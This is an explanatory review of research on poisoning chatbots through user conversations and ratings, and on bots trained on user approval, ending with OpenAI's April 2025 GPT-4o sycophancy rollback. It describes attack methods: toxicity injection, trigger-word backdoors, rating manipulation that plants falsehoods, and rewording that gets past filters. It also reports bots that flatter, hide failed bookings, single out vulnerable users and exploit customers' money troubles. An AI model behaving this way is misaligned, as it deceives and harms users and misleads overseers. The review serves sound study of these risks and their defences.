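In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) retrained two chatbots. One was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Meta had trained on conversations chosen to be empathetic and engaging. The researchers built the other, DD-BART, from a 140-million-parameter language model. Friendly chatbots played the ordinary users, and hostile software agents played the attackers. The researchers then trained each bot to reply the way its users had written, so the attackers' insults became training examples even though the attackers could not write the bot's side of the conversation.

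With 1% of conversations poisoned, the bots gave toxic replies to at most 0.2% of harmless messages, but DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to abusive messages rose from 0.6% to as much as 14%. A little poisoning therefore mostly taught the bots to answer abuse with abuse, and it took far more to make them respond that way to harmless messages. When the attackers poisoned 30% of conversations using a chatbot trained on abusive Reddit comments, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 22% of harmless messages and 61% of abusive ones. BlenderBot's figures were 8% and 40%.

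Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot was more resistant because its training data was carefully chosen, but the two bots also differed in size and design. If they are right, any developer could make a bot more resistant by choosing its training data carefully.

The researchers also tried a backdoor attack, which teaches a bot to misbehave only when a message contains a particular word. With 30% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART's replies were toxic about 90% of the time when a message contained the word, but only 3% of the time when a harmless message didn't. A tester who didn't know the word would have seen a nearly normal bot. The attack largely failed on BlenderBot when the attackers used varied insults. It worked almost completely when they used more repetitive ones, though a developer could spot those more easily.

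### Toxic replies without hostile users

A toxic reply from a retrained bot doesn't prove that the retraining caused it. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, tested bots that didn't learn from their users. They sent a million comments from 4chan's politics board, and more from Reddit, to a small BlenderBot and a bot trained on Twitter data. They rated the comments and replies with Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity.

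About 8% of the small BlenderBot's replies to the 4chan comments were toxic, and more than 60% of those toxic replies were to comments that Perspective had rated harmless. When asked "What was their conversation about?", the bot answered "it was about how you are a bad person." With the Reddit comments, harmless comments drew toxic replies in about 0.5% to 1.5% of exchanges, depending on the bot and the forum.

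The researchers then built ToxicBuddy, a program that writes harmless-looking questions likely to get toxic replies. They tested it on three bots they had not used to build it. Its best questions got toxic replies in 4% of exchanges with a mid-sized BlenderBot, and in almost 11% with a larger BlenderBot and with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Messages from ordinary polite conversations got toxic replies less than 1% of the time.

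The mid-sized BlenderBot is similar to the bot that Weeks and colleagues attacked. With 10% of its training conversations poisoned, their bot gave toxic replies to at most 2.7% of harmless messages, a smaller share than ToxicBuddy got from an unpoisoned bot. The two studies used different questions and different software to detect toxicity, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Measuring the effect of the poisoning itself requires putting the same questions to a bot retrained without the hostile messages, as Weeks and colleagues did. Their unpoisoned bots gave toxic replies to at most 0.04% of harmless messages, so the poisoning explains nearly all of the increase they found.

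The rates in the ToxicBuddy study are probably too high. When three of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 53% of Perspective's toxic ratings. Also, many of the supposedly harmless 4chan comments were leading questions about Jews or Israel that contained no rude words.

### What one user can do with ratings

Many developers train chatbots on user ratings instead of having them copy what users write. The user chooses the message and the rating, but the model writes the reply. This seems to limit the damage a user can do, because they can only reward replies the bot produces.

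Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around this limit. An attacker can write messages that make a chosen falsehood one of the bot's likely replies, then reward the falsehood whenever it appears. The attacker needs no access to the training data or the company's computers. The researchers tested the attack mainly on Zephyr, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5, which is the same size. They usually trained on 2,000 examples, with 200 from the attacker and the rest representing ordinary users.

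The first experiment measured what an attacker with privileged access could achieve by putting false answers and good ratings directly into the training data. The trained model chose the falsehood on 97% of questions that offered two answers and stated it in 93% of its answers to open questions.

An attacker with only a user's access had less success. Training raised the rate at which the model picked a false statement about an imaginary animal from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had written the messages. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the weaker attack left the model with no preference between truth and falsehood, and the stronger one left it moderately in favour of the falsehood. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

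However, people rarely offer a chatbot two answers to choose from. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model went back to what it had said before the attack, even with as many as 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary test where half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it stated the falsehood in 16% of its answers.

The attack was much more effective at making the model write insecure code. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the programs it wrote in response to open requests contained the security flaw that the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write such code, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. If they are right, hostile ratings are most dangerous when they encourage something a bot already does sometimes, such as flattery.

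The training method also matters. Those results came from a method that learns from separate thumbs up and thumbs down. The researchers repeated the animal test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. The model chose the falsehood about 11% of the time when offered two answers and stated it in 5% of open answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below the earlier 65%.

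The model's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test covering many academic subjects, it scored 63.2% before the attack with privileged access and 62.9% after it, and scores stayed around 60% when the attacker had only a user's access. A developer who checked a new version only with general tests would miss the damage. Finding it would take a question about the right subject, and a developer is unlikely to test a model on an imaginary animal without already suspecting a problem.

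### Why the number of bad examples can matter more than their share

Millions of honest users can counteract a few dishonest ones only if their messages or ratings bear on the same behaviour. Hillel and colleagues found a clear effect with 100 poisoned examples about financial news. They then raised the number of ordinary examples to 10,000, a hundred for each poisoned one, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other things and don't push it back.

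Larger experiments have found the same pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

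The researchers then further trained an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters on data that included examples of obeying harmful requests that contained a trigger. A given number of these bad examples worked about as well when mixed with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The researchers got similar results when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public service.

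These attackers had more power than ordinary users because they wrote the training examples themselves. A rare trigger also makes the attack especially easy, because no honest example contains the trigger and so none teaches the model to respond to it normally. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the safety training that companies normally do before releasing a model. In a separate test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

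The share of bad examples probably matters more when hostile and honest users disagree about the same thing. The trolls in the Meta study put false labels on the same kinds of messages that helpers were labelling correctly. The classifier's error rate rose steadily with the share of false labels, and when half the labels were false, it did little better than guessing. Similarly, examples meant to make a bot rude to everyone conflict with every polite conversation in the training data. This is an inference from the results of Ju and colleagues and Weeks and colleagues, since neither group varied the number of bad examples separately from their share.

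If narrow behaviours depend on the number of ratings that encourage them, rather than on their share of all ratings, a company does not become safe just by having more customers. Two hundred ratings are 10% of 2,000 but only 0.01% of two million, and one person could supply them in either case. It would take a prankster about a week of tedious work, and a devoted user of a companion app could easily give as many without meaning any harm.

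### What filters miss and what they discard

Weeks and colleagues tested a defence that removed toxic messages before training and screened the bot's replies afterwards. It reduced DD-BART's toxic replies to abusive messages from 61% to 5%. But it used the same classifier that had helped the researchers select the attackers' insults, so it was unusually well suited to catching them. When the attackers reworded their insults with readily available software, 18% of the replies were toxic despite the filter. Perspective, another toxicity classifier, caught only 17% of the original attack messages at its recommended setting. The researchers had to use a stricter setting, which would normally remove more harmless messages as well.

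Rude words are also the easiest kind of harm to filter. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested subtler examples, in which the reply agreed with a hateful remark, expressed a prejudice or ignored signs that the user was in danger. They trained a Llama 2 chatbot with 7 billion parameters on data that contained 10% such examples. Its rate of toxic replies to problem messages rose from 13% to 60%, and the best of three filters reduced it only to 44%. Perspective detected 20% of the replies that ignored a user in danger, and OpenAI's moderation tool detected 37%. In companion apps, catching these replies is presumably more important than catching swearing.

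When a filter flags an example, Optimus keeps the user's message and replaces the reply with a harmless one, either a stock sentence or a sympathetic answer written by another model. After training on the corrected data, it uses DPO to teach the bot to prefer the new replies to the originals. The bot can learn from these pairs to avoid similar replies that the filter missed. With the best filter, the toxic rate for the subtler examples fell to about 3%, compared with 13% for the unpoisoned bot. When Cheruvu and colleagues repeated the reworded attack on DD-BART, Optimus reduced the rate of toxic replies to abusive messages to 0.6%.

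A false alarm does less harm with this method than with deletion, since the bot loses one genuine reply but still sees the user's message. Conversation quality fell only slightly, and training took about twice as long. But the method depends on the filter recognising a fair number of bad examples of each kind. When the researchers weakened the filter so that it caught only 15% of the replies that agreed with hateful remarks, the bot's toxic rate was 46%. Their software for counting toxic replies missed about 40% of them in tests, so the true rates are probably all higher than those reported.

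A developer can block a model's bad replies without changing the model. Si and colleagues found that a safety filter reduced ToxicBuddy's best success rate at drawing toxic replies from the large BlenderBot from about 11% to 1%. But when the filter blocked a reply, a user who had asked a harmless question got no proper answer. Further training on conversations in which a bot recovers politely from a mistake disrupted the conversation less than the filter did, but it also prevented fewer toxic replies. ToxicBuddy's most effective questions still drew a toxic reply in about 6% of exchanges.

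None of these filters seems likely to stop the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, because a false statement about the stock market contains nothing toxic. Checking users' records might work better, since 200 approving ratings from one account for the same odd claim would look suspicious. But an attacker could spread the ratings across many accounts, leaving little to judge in any one record.

### How far the results apply to commercial chatbots

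The bots that Weeks and colleagues and Si and colleagues tested are tiny and incoherent by the standards of 2026, so their exact rates of toxic replies are a poor guide to how a current assistant would behave. The results on numbers and shares should carry over better, because Souly and colleagues found them across a wide range of model sizes. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which may make them both more capable and easier to poison.

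These experiments differ most from a real company's practice in how they train the model. Hillel and colleagues trained directly on ratings, with one example in ten coming from the attacker. OpenAI also scores replies for correctness and safety, so a false statement that users liked could still get a low score. Companies can also limit how many ratings they use from one account, remove near-duplicates and test new versions before release. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. They did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, but it produced the attacker's chosen reply about 43% of the time when they used their method on it, so a commercial model can supply the replies that the attack needs.

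The experiments also don't show what happens over time. Weeks and colleagues retrained their bots on one batch of conversations, and Ju and colleagues write that they did not study whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated rounds. A bot that became a little ruder might drive away its polite users and keep the ones who enjoyed the rudeness, which would make the next batch of data worse. Simulated users can't leave, so experiments that rely on them would miss this effect. Frequent updates would give a developer less time to notice the problem, but would also allow a faster fix.

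A small group of users, or even one, could probably shift a narrow behaviour in a system that trained on ratings without careful checks. It is much less clear how often that could happen in a well-defended commercial chatbot. The defences all depend on signs of bad data, such as abusive language or labels that conflict with other people's. A sincere user who gives a thumbs-up to every compliment shows neither sign, and a developer who discarded those ratings would be ignoring what many customers like.

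## Experiments that train a bot to win users' approval

A chatbot can learn to harm people without an attacker if enough of its users sincerely approve of harmful replies. Williams and colleagues showed this by training chatbots solely on approval from simulated users. They called the result feedback gaming and distinguished it from feedback tampering, in which a system changes the person who gives the ratings, for example by altering what they value. Making users fonder of a bot so that they rate everything higher would be closer to tampering. These experiments were very unlikely to produce that, because the bot replied only once or twice in each conversation.

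### The training loop

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model with 8 billion parameters. It had already been through safety training and, in most of the tests, almost never gave harmful replies.

In each round of training, the bot took part in 160 conversations per setting. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions described what the user hoped to hear. A compulsive shopper, for instance, "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the bot to write more replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and fewer like those in the thumbs-down ones, and used the new version in the next round. They continued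 until the ratings stopped rising.

A language model's replies vary at random, so some are slightly more indulgent than others. If the indulgent ones get better ratings, the next version is a little more indulgent on average, and its most indulgent replies go further than before. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, even though nobody had written harmful replies for the bot to copy.

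### What the bots learned

In the therapy setting, users told a counselling bot about a problem such as gambling, violence or theft, and approved when it supported what they wanted to do. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was buying lottery tickets and thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more. The trained bot called the plan clever and advised her to keep the stock levels right so nobody would notice.

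In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking software always returned an error, which the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the bot learned three ways to avoid mentioning them. It claimed the booking had gone through, questioned whether the user really wanted to make the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

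In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling or skipping their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The bot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. In the politics setting, the original model already tended to agree with users, and training made it agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

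The researchers acknowledge that real booking software does not always fail and that risky choices do not reliably turn out well. They were testing whether such behaviour could emerge, not how common it would be. They got similar results with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Harming 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This was least plausible in the therapy setting, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. Most now rewarded sound advice, and their profiles implied that they made their own decisions. The exploitable users still rewarded encouragement. The bot could read each user's profile before replying, much as a commercial assistant reads its stored notes.

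Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the bot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a related test, the researchers trained a bot with 10% exploitable users and gave it two versions of a profile of a man who was three days into quitting methamphetamine and exhausted at work. When the profile described him as overly dependent on the bot's guidance, the bot told him to take a small dose to get through the week. When it described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the bot suggested exercise or meditation.

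An invented example shows why a bot can win more approval by flattering only the exploitable users. Suppose these users, 2% of the total, approve of flattering replies 90% of the time and candid ones 30% of the time, while ordinary users approve of flattering replies 30% of the time and candid ones 80% of the time.

| What the bot does | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Is candid with everyone | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 | 0.790 |
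| Flatters everyone | 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.90 | 0.312 |
| Flatters only the exploitable 2% | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 | 0.802 |

Training on approval protects most users from flattery, because a bot that flattered everyone would get much lower ratings. But the bot gets its highest average rating by flattering only the exploitable users, so the training doesn't protect them. A company that tracked only the average would see approval rise by about one percentage point and might reasonably think the new version was slightly better.

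The honest majority of users does not prevent this, because they rate replies to people with different profiles. Similarly, the honest ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* were mostly about other subjects.

In practice, a bot may not know what kind of user it is talking to. If *p* is the probability that the user is exploitable, flattery earns an average approval of 0.30 + 0.60*p* and candour earns 0.80 − 0.50*p*, so flattery earns more when *p* is above about 45%. Better information about users lets the bot flatter more of the exploitable ones without losing approval from the rest.

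### Removing the word "gullible"

An obvious problem with the 2% result is that the exploitable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made it easy for the bot to identify whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues had the same worry, so they tried four versions of the therapy experiment without those descriptions.

The easiest version omitted the profiles, but the users' messages made it fairly clear who wanted encouragement. The bot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In a harder version, the messages revealed little about this. The bot struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

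Next, the researchers gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the bot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with users who would have preferred good advice.

In the last version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. Exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the bot learned to encourage the harmful plans of users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

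The bot can therefore use any visible trait to single out users, without recognising weakness, if people with that trait tend to approve of harmful replies. Affectionate messages could be such a trait, but only if attached users reward flattery or bad advice more than other people do. The published profiles describe trust and dependence, not affection, so the experiments don't settle whether they do. The four versions also had equal numbers of exploitable and ordinary users, so they don't show that a bot could pick out an exploitable 2% without being given a description of them.

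### When the bot cannot tell who wants flattery

If a bot cannot reliably tell which users reward flattery, it may flatter everyone a little more. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to comfort simulated users, rewarding it based on the user's mood at the end of the conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The bot could not see this wish, and the opening messages only weakly hinted at it. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

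They then tested the bots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. After training, that share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every additional 10% of users who wanted validation. When no users wanted validation, it stayed at about 34% to 36%.

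Asking for honesty hardly helped. When at-fault posters asked the bot to tell them directly if they were wrong, the trained models were 11 percentage points more likely than the original to clear them, compared with 13 points when they made no request. The trained models also cleared more of the innocent posters, and the difference in how they treated the two groups did not shrink, so they had become more lenient with everyone without getting worse at telling who was at fault.

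The researchers also trained bots that could see what each user wanted. These bots told at least 96% of the users who wanted validation that they were in the right, whether or not they were at fault, and judged at-fault users with other goals more harshly than the original model did. Williams and colleagues had found the same targeting.

What a bot knows about its users therefore affects which of them it harms. If attached users do reward flattery, a companion app with detailed memories of each person could learn to flatter the attached ones in particular. An app without that information would be more likely to do a little harm to all its users, including those who aren't attached to it.

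### Larger and newer models

More capable models might resist this kind of training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the users were exploitable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the others.

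In the therapy setting, larger models did less targeted harm (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They could please even the exploitable users in safer ways, such as by using a kinder tone. But in the other two settings, advice and politics, larger models did more harm (correlations of +0.81 and +0.72).

The settings differed in ways that may explain the reversal. In the therapy setting, the bot acted as a therapist and could read a description of the user's character. In the advice setting, it was a general assistant and had to infer what users wanted from the way they wrote. It told a 23-year-old who sounded eager to start smoking to stay thin for a modelling career "you'd be a fool not to try", but it suggested healthier ways to relax when a cautious new parent asked about smoking for stress. In further tests, Eshuijs and colleagues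 traced the reversal to features such as the bot's assigned role and how clearly the user's wishes showed. Larger models are probably better at picking up faint hints, which would make them better at targeting when hints are all they have.

The training method also affected the results. Williams and colleagues chose the best-rated and worst-rated conversations from a large batch, so one unusual harmful reply could enter the training data if the user liked it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message. A model that almost never gives harmful replies will rarely produce one in five attempts, so it has almost none to learn from. They conclude that this offers some protection, though not enough in the advice setting. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size trends may not hold for the much larger assistants of 2026.

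Recent models can target vulnerable people even without being trained to win users' approval. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and had simulated customers ask them for advice. One customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to accept a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

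Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do so. Across the nine openly available models, saying that money was tight rather than no issue raised the rate of such exploitation by about 10 percentage points, and anxiety raised it by about 7. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, which is mildly reassuring about lonely users, although the experiment tested only single replies about purchases and similar decisions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so a model can largely avoid this behavior.

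### Safety training, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of training on approval without the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy bot remained about as harmful, probably because the examples were ordinary conversations without the exploitable users' profiles and so did little to discourage bad behaviour towards those users. The safety examples did improve the bot's scores on safety tests, which made a harmful model look safer.

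The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, a strict five-point scale, or the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four methods was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the judge stopped the bot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The bot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by suggesting other dates or destinations. The judge could see the error messages and had been instructed that hiding an error from the user was deception, but it still missed much of this behaviour. Customers will eventually discover a false confirmation when they have no ticket, but they may never realise that the bot steered them away from a trip because the software was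 broken.

The filter backfired because users still disliked hearing about errors. When a bot avoided the subject in a way the judge didn't catch, it would earn good ratings, and training made that behaviour more common. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the bots still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations it had accepted.

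Asking the bot to think before answering did not help either. When the researchers had a trained therapy bot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one man's profile, they wrote that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The bot recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts.

Standard tests missed most of the damage. Those used by Williams and colleagues included one for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which check, for example, whether a model changes a correct quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was exploitable, and when only 2% were, scores were no different from the original model's. The tests contained none of the profiles that set off the harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no change on a standard sycophancy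 test, although their bots had become much more likely to excuse people who were at fault. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most safety scores from before training did not predict which models would go wrong, but models that scored badly for sycophancy tended to become more harmful in the advice setting.

A developer would do better to examine conversations like those used in training, separating users by what they reward. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the conversations. Targeted harm would also be harder to notice than the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which affected so many people that complaints came quickly. If a bot misbehaves with only one user in fifty, and those users are pleased, there may be no complaints.

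### Would real people reward harm?

Since the users were simulated, the 2% is a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people would encourage a chatbot to endorse theft or drug use. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users give such ratings, which they consider plausible. They also cite another team's study, in which training on human raters' judgements taught models to mislead the raters. Those raters should have been harder to exploit than users, because the models had no information about them.

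These experiments are good evidence that the problem can occur, but they do not settle how serious it is in practice, because real users rate replies inconsistently. Someone who is pleased to hear that one more bet is fine may not rate the reply at all, or may complain after losing the money.

There is better evidence that real people reward milder flattery. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years later, 530 of those people chatted with several models without knowing which was which. They preferred the models trained on the ratings to the original. On scales from 1 to 10, these models were about 0.5 points more sycophantic and 0.6 points more relationship-seeking, meaning they acted more like a friend and less like a tool. Participants gave higher scores to conversations with more of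 either trait, even after adjustment for reply length.

These effects are far smaller than those in the simulations, where models learned to recommend methamphetamine. Here, the model became half a point more flattering. But the ratings came from real people who hadn't been told what to like. A version of the model that learned each participant's preferences separately scored only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the version trained on everyone's ratings together, so adapting to individuals added little in this case. The participants were paid volunteers who had short conversations with unfamiliar bots, so the study can't show what people attached to a bot would reward.

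Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in much the same order as real people did, and rewarded sycophancy about as much. But even after reading a participant's conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite of the four models only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The simulated users also flattered the bots far more than real people did. The bot's next reply tended to be more flattering after a real person became more flattering, but less flattering after a simulated user did. An experiment with simulated users could therefore miss a cycle of mutual flattery that occurs with real ones.

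A bot trained on simulated approval can also become more persuasive to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. Harmful content, such as false claims, became more common in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to be truthful. When real people compared sales pitches from one trained model with the original model's, they chose the trained model's 56% of the time. Only 2.6% of that model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3% before training, so false claims can't explain most of its advantage.

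### Choosing replies that keep people talking

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) treated a user's continued chatting as a sign of approval, using real conversations from the public release of BlenderBot 3. They trained a small program on 3.1 million of the bot's messages to predict whether the user would answer a given message or leave. The bot then wrote 20 possible replies, and the program chose the one most likely to get an answer. The chatbot's weights never changed, so the method could only select from replies the bot might have given anyway.

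The researchers compared several signals in this way, using 200 replies for each.

| Program chose replies predicted to get | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (original bot) | 17% | 9% |
| Any answer | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies to keep the conversation going made the bot more controversial and less friendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking people into answering. Paid judges did not prefer these replies to the original bot's, but they did prefer replies chosen to draw joyful answers, which were also much less controversial. With only 200 replies per signal, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the difference between replies chosen to get any answer and those chosen to get a joyful one is large.

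Training a bot to get happy replies from users is not safe either. The simulated therapy patients were happy to be told to gamble, and the BlenderBot study did not check whether the chosen replies were more flattering or gave worse advice. Meta later found that predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting are too easy to game to use directly in reinforcement learning (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026).

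The study's results also concern only the user's next message. The researchers tried to predict how much more a user would write in the whole conversation, but dropped the idea because their predictions were right less than 60% of the time. Most of BlenderBot's users were probably curious strangers who could leave at any moment, and a provocative remark may be a good way to hold a stranger's attention. A devoted user of a companion app would answer almost anything, so provocation would gain little. The main exception is when that user wants to stop for the night. A bot selected for getting one more message would then do best with replies that make it hard to leave.

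## What companies found when they trained on users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train GPT-4o. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. This was close to a repeat, with real people, of the experiments in which bots learned to win simulated users' approval. Meta and Chai Research, which runs a companion app, have also published results from training on users' reactions. The three companies' data cover far more people than any academic study, but each company decided what to measure and publish.

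### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update reached all users on April 25. OpenAI later wrote that besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

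The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer more agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory increase flattery in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

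OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, but made-up scores can illustrate the problem. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The total score is a weighted average, with a weight of *w* on the user signal and 1 − *w* on the main reward. The candid reply then scores 1.0 − 0.7*w*, and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

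| Weight of the user signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

A flattering reply scores higher once the user signal's weight exceeds 0.4. Below that, users' preference for flattery narrows the gap but doesn't change which reply scores higher. If a developer made three changes that each added 0.15 to the weight, each would pass a test by itself, but together they would make flattery the better strategy. Real training is less abrupt because it compares many replies that differ in many ways. Still, changes that looked harmless separately may have gone wrong in combination in roughly this way.

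### Why the tests favoured release

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of questions, checked it for safety, had experienced staff talk to it and gave it to a small number of users. The safety checks mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

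The trial on users was an A/B test: OpenAI randomly gave some users the new version and compared their behaviour with that of users who still had the old one. Because the assignment was random, the test gave good evidence that the new version caused any difference. But OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used ChatGPT, so a version that won people over with flattery would look like a success. Thumbs ratings were also a poor check on a model trained on them, because any bias in them would affect both the training and the test.

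Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that the version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since admitted that some expert testers found the model slightly off, and that it was wrong to put users' positive signals first.

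The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but OpenAI's version makes the problem sound harder to see.

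Complaints began right after the release, mostly from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. People who post about chatbots online may dislike flattery more than people who quietly click thumbs-up. OpenAI has not published ratings from the days when everyone had the new version, so most users may have liked it the whole time.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. So the rollback removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

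In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a second statement a few days later, it promised to test for sycophancy, to let personality problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good, to try some versions on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. It did not promise in either statement to stop training on users' ratings.

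GPT-4o also learned from user signals other than thumbs. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the model had learned from head-to-head comparisons, in which ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the *Journal* that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. If users' choices had already shaped the model, withdrawing one update would not have removed their influence.

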